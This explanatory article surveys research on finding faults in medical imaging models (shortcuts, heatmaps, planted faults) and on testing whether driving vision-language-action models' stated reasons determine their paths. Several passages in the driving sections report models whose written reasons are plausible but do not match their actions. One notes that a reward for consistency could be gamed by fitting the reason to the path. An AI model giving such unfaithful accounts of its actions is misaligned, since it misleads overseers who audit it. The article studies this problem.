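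Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is both accurate and readable. It adds up separate contributions:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability of death and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve showing how one factor, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of factors. With 46 factors and 10 pairs, the model can be shown in full with 56 graphs. The team trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 and 0.849 for two opaque methods built from many decision trees.

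The asthma graph again showed a lower risk, as did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed the last two. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains these too, and would edit those graphs if further investigation confirmed it. The heart-rate graph exposed a different problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had entered normal rates that way.

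A baseline of −2.2 in log-odds corresponds to a 10% risk. If asthma contributed −0.5, the patient's risk would be about 6%, and if a doctor redrew the graph so that asthma contributed +0.5, it would be about 15% (both contributions are invented). The right value cannot be estimated from the data because so few asthma patients went without intensive care, so the edit replaces a number known to be dangerous with a doctor's estimate.

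The developer does not have to test whether a model like this uses asthma, because the graph is part of the calculation. The graph does not show why the pattern exists, and someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to explain it. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, describes the same model as good enough for a health insurer but in need of repair before it can guide treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, and asthma patients do survive under that care.

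The case also shows that measuring a model's accuracy at other hospitals can miss a dangerous fault. If those hospitals also send asthma patients to intensive care, the faulty model will still predict these patients' deaths accurately.

### Why images are harder

The approach requires inputs that are individually meaningful and few enough to inspect. Caruana and colleagues also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was about as accurate as the best opaque method, but it had 3,956 factors, far too many to inspect one by one. The researchers therefore showed the six largest contributions to the prediction for each of three patients.

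An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, provides about 50,000 inputs. A curve relating the brightness of one pixel to the risk of pneumonia would be easy to read but useless. The network that Zech and colleagues used has nearly seven million adjustable numbers, most of which combine pixels into patterns.

Developers can partly solve this problem by giving findings, instead of pixels, to the readable model. The pneumonia data already included findings such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lung) taken from chest X-rays. A developer can then see how much weight the model gives each finding, but not how a person or another model arrived at it. If a neural network supplies the finding, that network can rely on a shortcut the developer can't see.

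### X-rays that give away the hospital

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on images from the first two sources to detect pneumonia. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The result was largely explained by pneumonia being far more common in the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% of which carried the label, than in the NIH images, where 1.2% did. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861 on the mixed set. The network scored only 0.805 and 0.733 when tested on each source separately. Another network, trained to identify the source of an image, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

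Heatmaps of the second network, which recognised hospitals, highlighted the metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. The token has become the standard example of a shortcut, but these heatmaps do not explain the network that diagnosed pneumonia. The hospital network also did not need the token. The researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions and found that, on average, about 36 of them were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the tokens would have fixed very little.

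The researchers tested whether a pneumonia network uses a patient's hospital to make its predictions by building training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals, with 5% pneumonia overall. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
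| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network appeared to perform on images from the hospitals it was trained on. This gain disappeared on images from Indiana, though the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. The gains at the training hospitals are large and clear.

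Training and testing at a single hospital would not have avoided the problem. A network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray from Mount Sinai was taken on the wards or in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

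### Swapping markers on COVID-19 X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) applies nearly the whole procedure to one type of model. Many teams had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a detector could use any difference between the sources to classify an image. DeGrave and colleagues trained such a detector on 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. Its predictive performance fell by half on images from hospitals around Valencia.

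They then checked whether the gap had a harmless cause. Simpler models did no better on the Valencia images. The positive images from publications might have shown more obvious disease, so they counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained.

Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the left-right markers, printed arrows, image edges and shoulders. The team also trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive-looking ones and back. It changed the haziness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added and removed markers.

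To test their suspicion that the model relied on the markers, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image and compared the effect with swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the model's odds of COVID-19 for the negative image about a million-fold and lowered them for the positive image by a factor of nearly 300. Only about four of the random patches raised the negative image's score more, and none lowered the positive image's score as much. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative image, where they tend to appear in positive images, also raised the score far more than nearly all random patches did.

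DeGrave and colleagues also point out that some shortcuts still work at new hospitals. A network can recognise a patient's sex or position in images from those hospitals, and if these are correlated with COVID-19 there too, they will raise its score on the external test. The researchers conclude that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their detector's performance, less than the external test alone would suggest. They did not go on to build a repaired detector.

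### Heatmaps from a scrambled network

Heatmaps gave DeGrave and colleagues good leads, but some heatmap methods would produce much the same picture whatever the network had learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checks whether the heatmap changes. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise the labels, and compares its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct ones. Both tests compare heatmaps by visual inspection and with mathematical measures of image similarity.

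Grad-CAM passed both checks, as did plain gradients, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the output. Guided backpropagation, which traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative contributions, failed. Its maps still outlined a bird sharply after everything the network had learned about birds was erased. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that draws outlines without any training. For two other methods, the numerical values changed but the pictures looked much the same, so a developer judging by eye would have missed the damage to the network.

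A method that fails a sanity check may still suit some purposes. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the images and the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network, not that a developer can use the map to find a fault.

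### Planting faults on purpose

Researchers test whether an explanation exposes faults by putting a known fault into a model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this for 15 attribution methods in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, mostly with networks that tell birds from dogs. They also showed 54 people the predictions and heatmaps of a dog-breed classifier and asked how likely they were to recommend it for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three of the heatmap methods, the median ratings for a sound model were 4, 4 and 3.

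| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | The background stood out | Hesitated (2, 2, 3) |
| 10% of training labels flipped | Similar maps for a training image whether its label was right or wrong | Rejected the model (1, 2, 1) |
| Trained weights replaced with random ones | Guided backpropagation and related methods barely changed | Rejected the model |
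| Images of a type absent from training | Often looked like the maps of a suitable model, though the ranking of pixels differed | Rejected the model |

The heatmaps revealed the background shortcut but were poor at revealing the other faults. Participants were better at catching the other faults than the shortcut, because they rejected models whose predictions were visibly wrong and paid little attention to the heatmaps. Most participants who saw the model with the shortcut said its heatmap had highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues note that the participants could judge the breeds for themselves. People with no knowledge of the subject might rely on the heatmaps more.

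### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Every image in the bird and dog test contained the shortcut, but a developer may be looking at heatmaps of images that lack it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using dog photographs, knee X-rays, and hand X-rays that show a child's bone age. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on this signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. They counted the model as faulty if more than 85% of those images moved into the class with the planted signal, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

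The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the tester knew about it and ran them on tagged images, but they gave no usable warning on images without it. By the study's scale, most methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and the normal model, so someone with both models might have noticed a difference. But a developer rarely has a fault-free version to compare against, and the difference would not have identified a tag that was absent from the image. The heatmaps handled the blur badly even when the tester knew to look for it.

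Heatmaps can also produce false alarms, which are just as much of a problem for developers. When an image contained a tag, heatmaps of the normal model also highlighted it, although that model did not use it. A highlighted hospital marker therefore does not prove that a model relies on a shortcut, and a developer who retrains the model because of that evidence alone may be trying to fix a fault that does not exist.

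A different method, TCAV, did better on this point. The tester supplies example images of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and TCAV measures how strongly the model's output depends on that concept. It detected the tag and the stripes with few false alarms, but did not detect the blur. It can test only the concepts that the tester thinks to supply.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. Some saw heatmaps, TCAV results or the most influential training images, and a control group saw only predictions. Among people who had not been warned of a possible shortcut, the median rating of the faulty model was 4 in the control group and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people less willing to recommend the model but did not lead them to reject it. Among people who had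 been warned, only those who saw TCAV results rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

*Post hoc Explanations* suggests that heatmaps may not reveal shortcuts that nobody already suspected, though this result depends partly on the measure of success. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another measure, under which some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts.

### Agreement with radiologists and with the model

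Developers of medical models more often check heatmaps against radiologists' markings than against planted faults. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* compared Grad-CAM maps of 912 CT images with tumour outlines drawn by radiologists. The overlap, which is the shared area divided by the total area covered by either, averaged 0.72. The maps scored 0.91 on a simpler test of whether they point to the tumour. They missed or barely highlighted a few tumours, most of which were faint or under 3 millimetres across.

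For *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps from a chest X-ray classifier. They judged that 95% matched the expected abnormality at least partly, and they saw attention to artefacts in 9%. Those nine images are the most useful result for a developer, who can edit them to test whether the artefacts affect the model's predictions. However, the review covered only X-rays that the model had classified correctly, so it left out the errors, where a search for faults would normally begin.

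Such comparisons measure whether a heatmap is plausible. Other measures test whether it is faithful, but they can contradict each other. Suppose a network reports pneumonia at 90% if it detects either a hospital marker or a printed label, and at 5% if it detects neither. For an image that contains both, a heatmap highlights only the marker. If the developer blanks out everything except the marker, the output stays at 90%, which suggests that the heatmap found the cause. But the output also stays at 90% if the developer deletes only the marker, which suggests that the heatmap found nothing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A developer should therefore choose the measure that fits the planned repair. For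 example, a developer who plans to remove the marker from the training images should use the deletion test, because it shows how the network responds without the marker.

### Auditing with generated X-rays

Developers can't add a disease to an X-ray by cutting and pasting, as they can with a marker. Image generators now let them add a finding to a real X-ray while leaving most of the rest unchanged. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) used such edits to look for a subtler shortcut, in which a model treats one disease as evidence for all the others. They made six copies of each normal X-ray, added a different finding to each copy, and ran four existing models on the images.

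All four models raised their predictions for diseases that the generator had not added. In one model, an added finding moved the patient up the ranking for pneumonia or fluid in the lungs by 58 to 75 percentile points. The least affected model still raised its predictions for every disease when the generator added a lung mass.

The test's reliability depends on how realistic the generated images are and whether they show only the requested abnormality. A radiologist and a trainee radiologist each examined 400 of the images, and together judged 93% realistic. They found the requested abnormality in 89 to 99% of cases for the six findings that the team kept. But they saw no real X-rays for comparison, so they may have rated the images too favorably. They also found an enlarged heart in 35 to 50% of the images that were supposed to show something else, and in 92% of those with added fluid in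 the lungs. A model that reports an enlarged heart in such an image may therefore be correct.

Cooke and colleagues then trained a new model on real and generated images together. Its AUC was 3 to 19% higher than that of a comparable model on data from the sources used to build the classifier and the generator, and 1 to 11% higher for five of six diseases on data from other sources. Most of the false links between diseases disappeared. When the team retested the model, however, they found that the repair had introduced a new fault. Each generated image had only one added finding, so the model had learned to underrate a disease when another was present.

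*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) comes closer to a planted-fault test. The researchers trained classifiers for fluid around the lungs on data in which the view of the X-ray predicted the diagnosis to varying degrees, then tested them on generated images of the same chests in the opposite view. As the bias grew, the AUC declined gradually on the original images but fell towards chance on the generated ones. The study also tests generated images as a way to correct the bias, and uses a different generator for the audit so that a classifier cannot pass just by adapting to the quirks of one generator.

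Realism may not be the right goal. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) argues that the best image for an audit is the one closest to the original that the classifier labels as diseased. The method uses no generator. It tests which parts of the image the classifier depends on and alters those, which avoids stray changes such as the enlarged hearts. But the altered image may look unlike anything a scanner would produce, and then it reveals less about how the classifier will perform on real patients' scans.

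### Searching for concepts inside the network

All of these tests except the heatmaps require someone to think of the marker, the view or the disease first. A sparse autoencoder might shorten that step. It is a second network that rewrites the clinical model's internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active for any image. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as a pacemaker, and a developer can read through the list for anything that should not be there.

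In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to general-purpose medical image models. Ten features recovered up to 87.8% of the original performance on downstream tasks, and a language model could name individual features. Ten features are few enough to inspect, but the experiment measured how well they preserve information, not whether anyone used them to find a fault.

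In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the company Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to automatically pick out misleading cues in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They then trained a classifier with a penalty for letting its answer depend on those cues. Accuracy in the worst-served patient group rose to the highest level possible in the test. In the test data, a misleading cue went together with the diagnosis, so it is not yet clear how well the method finds weaker shortcuts. The researchers caution that training against an internal signal can move the unwanted information to where the original detector no longer picks it up, which is another reason to retest by changing the input.

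### Faults found and hours spent

A hospital or company would most like to know whether explanations help its developers find more faults, or find them faster, than error analysis alone, but none of the experiments described here measured that. In the two studies with human participants, people judged whether a model was fit for use, and neither study recorded how many faults they found or how long they took. The control group in the 2022 study saw predictions without the breakdown of errors by subgroup that a competent developer would make. The audits with generated X-rays and sparse autoencoders measured the models, not the people using the tools.

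Explanations helped to find faults in some of the historical cases but were not needed in all of them. Reading the model revealed the asthma rule, which no accuracy score would have shown. For the pneumonia networks, a table of disease rates by hospital would have suggested a problem without any heatmaps. With the COVID-19 detector, testing at other hospitals showed that there was a fault, and heatmaps then helped to narrow down the cause.

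A fair trial of explanations would give two groups of developers the same models with the same hidden faults. Both groups would see the models' errors sorted by hospital, scanner and patient group, and one group would also have explanations. The researchers would count the real faults and false leads each group found and the hours it spent. Sorting errors takes little work and needs no special software, so a developer can reasonably start there and use explanations to investigate the failures that sorting does not account for.

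## Testing whether a driving model's stated reasons determine its path

The developer of a clinical model needs extra software to produce a heatmap, but a vision-language-action model writes an explanation each time it plans a path, for example "Slow down for the cyclist ahead". The car then slows down, but not necessarily for that reason. The model writes the sentence before it plans the path, so researchers can test whether the stated reason affects the path by changing the sentence and checking whether the path changes too.

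### From camera images to a sentence and a path

Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced a family of such models, which now includes Alpamayo 1.5. The model receives the last two seconds of video and a record of the car's movement. In Nvidia's experiments, the video came from two front cameras. An image encoder cuts each picture into patches and converts them into tokens, which are lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words. A picture of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens. The language model then writes its reason one token at a time.

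A smaller network, the action expert, plans the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them over a few steps into accelerations and curvatures, ten of each per second for about six seconds. Simple equations of motion turn these into positions on the road. At every step, the action expert uses the language model's internal numbers for the images, the car's movement and the sentence. Camera information can therefore affect the path with or without passing through the sentence, and nothing in the design forces the action expert to use the sentence. Writing a 40-token sentence takes 70 of the 99 milliseconds needed to produce a plan on Nvidia's test hardware.

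Nvidia trained the model on 700,000 video segments of human driving, each labelled with a decision and its causes, so that it would learn to give reasons. The people and language models that wrote the labels could cite only causes from the two seconds before the decision, so that no reason would mention something the driver had not yet seen. But they also saw what the driver did next, and chose the decision to match it. The model therefore learned to write the reasons an observer would give for a driver's behaviour.

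*Alpamayo-R1* argues that readable reasons make the model easier to interpret and could allow safety checks while the car is driving. It also reports that a model trained with reasons left the road in 11% of runs through 75 difficult simulated scenarios, versus 17% for one trained without them. This result is a good argument for training on reasons, but it does not show that the reasons are faithful. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning that improves driving "functional" and point out that such reasoning may not reflect how the model chose its action.

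### True, matching or causal

If the model writes "Slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", an auditor can ask whether there is a pedestrian who matters to the car, whether the planned path has the car slow down, and whether changing the sentence would change the path. In their survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, Nvidia researchers Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn against treating such questions as one. A planner may ignore a correct description of the scene, or rely on a wrong one and do something dangerous.

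The sentence a driving model gives as its reason can be true and match the path without affecting it. A pedestrian in the images may cause the braking and the sentence separately, much as a passenger may correctly remark on why the driver braked. The sentence still names the right cause, so it is faithful this time. But the auditor can't be sure the next one will be, because nothing in the model ties the sentence to the path. If the path does depend on the sentence, the auditor can learn at least part of what determined the path by reading it.

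Whether the reasons are true depends a good deal on the model and the test. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with 7,285 questions about which things in a street scene affect the car. For example, a green light might affect it now, a pedestrian on the kerb could affect it within half a second, and a parked car on the shoulder might be irrelevant. Alpamayo 1.5 answered 36.9% correctly, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. A general-purpose model from the same Cosmos-Reason line as Alpamayo's language model scored 70.6%. Alpamayo's score does not mean that most of its reasons are false, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong and Alpamayo was trained to write driving reasons, not to answer test questions.

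Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) used *VLADriveBench*, a set of tests from Uber, to check the sentences that models write while driving in the CARLA simulator. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane, Alpamayo 1.5 mentioned the pedestrian at 76 to 86% of steps, depending on the distance, and mentioned something that was not there at 17 to 19%. In the same scenes, ORION, a research model trained to drive in CARLA, mentioned something that was not there at 50 to 72% of steps. Close to a red light, ORION got the colour right only 54% of the times it mentioned the light.

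### Editing the sentence

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a driving model's stated reason affects its path. Using recorded drives on real roads, the researchers edited the reasons given by four models: Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5, ORION and AutoVLA, another research model.

1. Run the model on a scene and keep the reason it writes.
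2. Feed the same reason back in unchanged and record the path, which serves as the baseline.
3. Replace the reason with an edited one, keep the images, the car's movement and the random seed the same, and record the new path.
4. Do the same with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.
5. Blank out the cameras and record how far the path moves.

The paraphrase is needed because a network may react to any change of wording. It is a control, like the random patches in DeGrave and colleagues' marker test. The effect of an edit $T$ in scene $s$ is

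$$\Delta_T(s)=D\big(a_T(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)-D\big(a_{\text{para}}(s),\,a_{\text{self}}(s)\big)$$

where $a_T$, $a_{\text{para}}$ and $a_{\text{self}}$ are the paths after the edit, after the paraphrase and with the model's own reason, and $D$ is the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. Dividing the mean of $\Delta_T$ by $C_{\text{cam}}$, the average distance the path moves when the cameras go blank, puts models with different habits on one scale.

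Edits such as changing "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side" to "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side" moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres. The effect of the edits was therefore 19.46% of the camera effect, the largest for any change of meaning in this model. The table gives the effects as percentages of the camera effect, calculated from the published distances. The AutoVLA and ORION figures come from one set of drives and the Alpamayo figures from another.

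| Edit to the reason | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 19 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace it with dots | 17 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 1 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Negate the decision with a fixed template | 1 | 4 | 3 | 18 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 8 | −1 | 15 | 19 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted much more to missing text than to text with a different meaning. AutoVLA showed the same pattern on the drives used for the Alpamayo models. Part of the reaction to missing text may be a malfunction, since a model that has always had a reason to work with may behave oddly without one. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that an edited reason should still be one the model could plausibly have written, and that changes to irrelevant wording should not change the action.

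Alpamayo 1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Replacing its reason with one that stated the wrong decision changed its path, but deleting the reason changed the path no more than paraphrasing it did. A likely explanation is that the model's own reason usually repeats what the action expert already gets from the images, so the text matters only when it contradicts them. If so, an edit that changes the path shows that the model can use the text, but not that the text determined the original path.

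The 19.46% figure compares the effect of editing the reason with the effect of blanking the cameras, so it is not the share of the path that the reason explains. Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, and the correct response to "nudge right" may be a shift of less than a metre, so a car could carry out the edited decision correctly and still score low. At the end of the path, the edit moved the car 2.09 metres further than a paraphrase did, which is more than half the width of a typical lane and about 23% of the camera effect. But $D$ measures only distance, so a path that moved two metres the wrong way would count as much as one that moved two metres in line with the new decision.

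### Erasing the object from the images

Manalu and colleagues also tested whether the objects a model names in its reasons affect its path. They erased the named object, such as a stopped truck, from every frame in which it appeared and ran the model again. The software also removes shadows and reflections, and they discarded any scene in which a trace remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. They made edited images for 425 objects that the two Alpamayo models and AutoVLA had named.

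The new reasons did not describe the erased objects as present, which is good evidence that the text depends on what the cameras show. The path did not always change with the text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. Once the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet it planned nearly the same path. The truck therefore probably did not determine the path. Manalu and colleagues inspected the cases by eye and do not report how many times the text changed but the path did not.

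A driving model's path can also change while its stated reasons stay the same. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Steering*, cite an experiment by Feng and colleagues in which small changes to the images altered Alpamayo-R1's driving, in some cases enough to cause a collision, but didn't alter its reasons. The images must have affected the path without going through the text.

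### Left, right and the bend in the road

In a simpler comparison, Manalu and colleagues edited nothing and checked whether the path ended on the stated side in scenes where the model had written that it would go left or right. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 scenes (93%), compared with 71 of 155 (46%) for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 (49%) for Alpamayo-R1, both close to the 50% expected by chance. The AutoVLA figure comes from a different set of drives, but on the Alpamayo drives its path still matched in 66 of 74 scenes (89%).

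The measure behind Alpamayo's apparently damning result has a weakness, because the paper describes no correction for the curve of the road. A car that follows a bend to the left will end up on the left even if it nudges right within its lane. Over a distance $d$, a bend of radius $R$ shifts the road sideways by about $d^2/2R$. A car at 15 metres per second covers 90 metres in six seconds, so even a gentle bend with a radius of 1,000 metres shifts the end of the path by about 4 metres. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge as a temporary offset within the lane, or a brief crossing of the line and return. The shift from the bend can easily be larger than the nudge, and the car may be back in the middle of its lane by the time the path ends.

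If most of Alpamayo's statements were about nudges, and the roads bent left and right equally often, the measure would give about 50% even for a model that carried out every nudge. AutoVLA could score well on the same roads if its statements were mostly about turns at junctions, where the path ends far to one side. This would fit its results on the first set of drives, where its "left" and "right" paths ended 7 metres apart at the median, compared with 1 centimetre for Alpamayo 1.5. Manalu and colleagues do not separate turns from nudges, so the 84 scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 went the other way probably include both real contradictions and cases where the road bent that way. A fairer measure would be the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane.

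AutoVLA's high score does not show that its stated reasons determine its path either. Changing the meaning of those reasons moved the path by at most 10% of the camera effect on either set of drives. The model also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both a sentence about turning left and a path that turns left.

### Agreement without causation in ORION

Nguyen and colleagues found the same combination in ORION. They first used language models to classify each statement as a reason to speed up, hold speed or slow down, then compared this with the speed the driving model requested. ORION's text matched its actions at 74 to 100% of the points they measured, depending on the scene and the distance to the hazard. For Alpamayo 1.5, the range was 13 to 100%. It tended to brake early and was already crawling while its text still gave reasons to slow down.

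Before replacing the text, they tested the procedure by putting each model's own text back in, and the paths stayed the same apart from rounding errors. When they then gave ORION text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, with the decision to slow down and stop, its average speed rose from 6.5 to 8.2 metres per second.

One text did make ORION slow down, even though it recommended keeping the current speed. ORION had written it during an earlier run. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted this text at every step, the path planned for the next three seconds became an average of 0.437 metres shorter. Shuffling the words at random, which destroyed the meaning, still shortened the path by 0.429 metres. Replacing the text with the word "depicts", repeated many times, shortened it by 0.846 metres. ORION's text does influence its path, but through learned associations with particular words and with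 the text's length, not through what the text means. Someone who had checked only whether the reasons agreed with the path would have judged ORION's reasons the more trustworthy.

### A car that was not there

The same experiment gave a very different result for Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty simulated street, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the model's stated reason at every step with a sentence about stopping for a stationary car in the lane. After 5.9 seconds, the model's car had travelled 20.1 metres less than in the unedited runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1 to 23.0 metres over seven runs. A sentence about a pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. A sentence about accelerating on a clear road lengthened the individual plans slightly but made no measurable difference to the distance driven.

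The model's own sentences also seem to have affected its driving. On a quiet suburban route, Alpamayo 1.5 kept getting stuck while it wrote about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and it did not finish in any of four attempts. When the sentence about accelerating replaced them, it finished every time.

This influence is itself a safety problem. Nguyen and colleagues put real obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text describing a clear road. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had always stopped when the model used its own reasons. It still stopped for a car that filled the lane. A model whose path depends on its reasons is easier to audit than a model like ORION, but it is also more likely to crash because of a false reason.

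### Reconciling the results for Alpamayo 1.5

A phantom car that shortens the path by 20 metres seems hard to reconcile with an effect at most 19% as large as that of blanking the cameras. It is even harder to reconcile with a test by Chembu and colleagues, in which giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in a single scene did not change its path at all. That last result matters least, because the images in that one scene may have left no room for doubt.

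Much of the remaining gap comes from repetition. In the 20-metre experiment, the car drove the path it had planned, received the false sentence again, and planned another slowdown from its new, lower speed. In a single plan, the sentence about the stationary car shortened the distance planned for the next two seconds by only 0.39 metres. If the extra braking were constant, the difference would grow with the square of time and reach about 3.5 metres after six seconds. Manalu and colleagues' strongest edit moved the end of the path by 2.1 metres on real roads. These two figures are much closer than the studies' headline results, though the comparison is rough because the 3.5 metres covers only forward distance and the 2.1 metres covers movement in any direction.

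The simulator probably accounts for some of what is left. Alpamayo learned from real video, which looks different from CARLA's computer-generated streets. Nguyen and colleagues expect this difference to make the images influence the plans less and the text influence them more, so they treat their effect sizes as upper limits. The direction of the effects is more certain, because sentences about stopping shortened the plans and sentences about accelerating lengthened them.

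The studies also measured different manoeuvres. Nguyen and colleagues measured only how far forward the car went, while the left-or-right comparison concerned only steering. Alpamayo 1.5 may set its speed from its text and its steering mostly from the images, which would explain both results even without the problem of bends. Manalu and colleagues' edits changed speed, direction or both, and their averages do not separate these changes. The problem of bends does not affect the edits, because each one compares two paths on the same stretch of road.

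On this evidence, Alpamayo 1.5's reasons have some influence on its speed, probably less on real roads than in the simulator, and nobody has yet shown how much they influence its steering. To test both effects, researchers could insert "nudge left" and "nudge right" into the model's reasons for the same real scene and measure which way the path moves, then insert "slow down" and "speed up" and measure how the speed changes. Until then, an investigator should not accept "nudged right for the truck" as the cause of a swerve, though a mismatch between text and path may still help engineers spot a fault.

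### Training models to give faithful reasons

Nvidia tried to make a driving model's stated reasons match its paths through reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. In an experiment with a small version of Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia at first rewarded only the quality of the reason, as graded by another AI model against a reference answer. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the consistency score, which measures how often the reason matched the path, fell from 0.62 to 0.53. The reasons had become more plausible but described the car's own behaviour less accurately. When Nvidia added a reward for matching the path, the consistency score rose to 0.85 and the average grade stayed at 4.5.

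A model rewarded for matching its reason and its path can get the reward either by planning a path that follows from the reason or by writing a reason that suits the path it would have planned anyway. Only an editing test can distinguish the two. In both editing studies, the meaning of the text had more effect on Alpamayo 1.5, which had reinforcement learning, than on the released version of Alpamayo-R1, which did not. This is encouraging, but reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. Manalu and colleagues describe the two models as differing only in this last stage of training, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report that version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

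Foutter and colleagues wanted to reward a driving model for more than matching its path to the last sentence of its reasoning. They first compared Alpamayo models on 200 scenes, before and after reinforcement learning, and found that the path often improved even when the reason stayed the same or got worse. Their own model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and then plans a path. They trained a second model, Pinocchio, to judge five links: whether the description fits the images, the justification fits the description, the decision fits the justification, and the path fits both the decision and the justification. They used Pinocchio's judgments as part of the driving model's reward.

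On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, a country absent from the training data, all five links held for Pinocchio in 61.4% of cases. The figure was 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths, and 57.5% for one whose reward came from comparing its reasons with an expert's. Pinocchio's average path error was slightly higher than that of the model trained on paths alone, at 4.32 metres compared with 4.17. However, Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and judged the final results, so Pinocchio may partly have learned what Gemini accepts. Gemini had agreed with the majority of four human judges on 87 to 95% of the examples, depending on the link.

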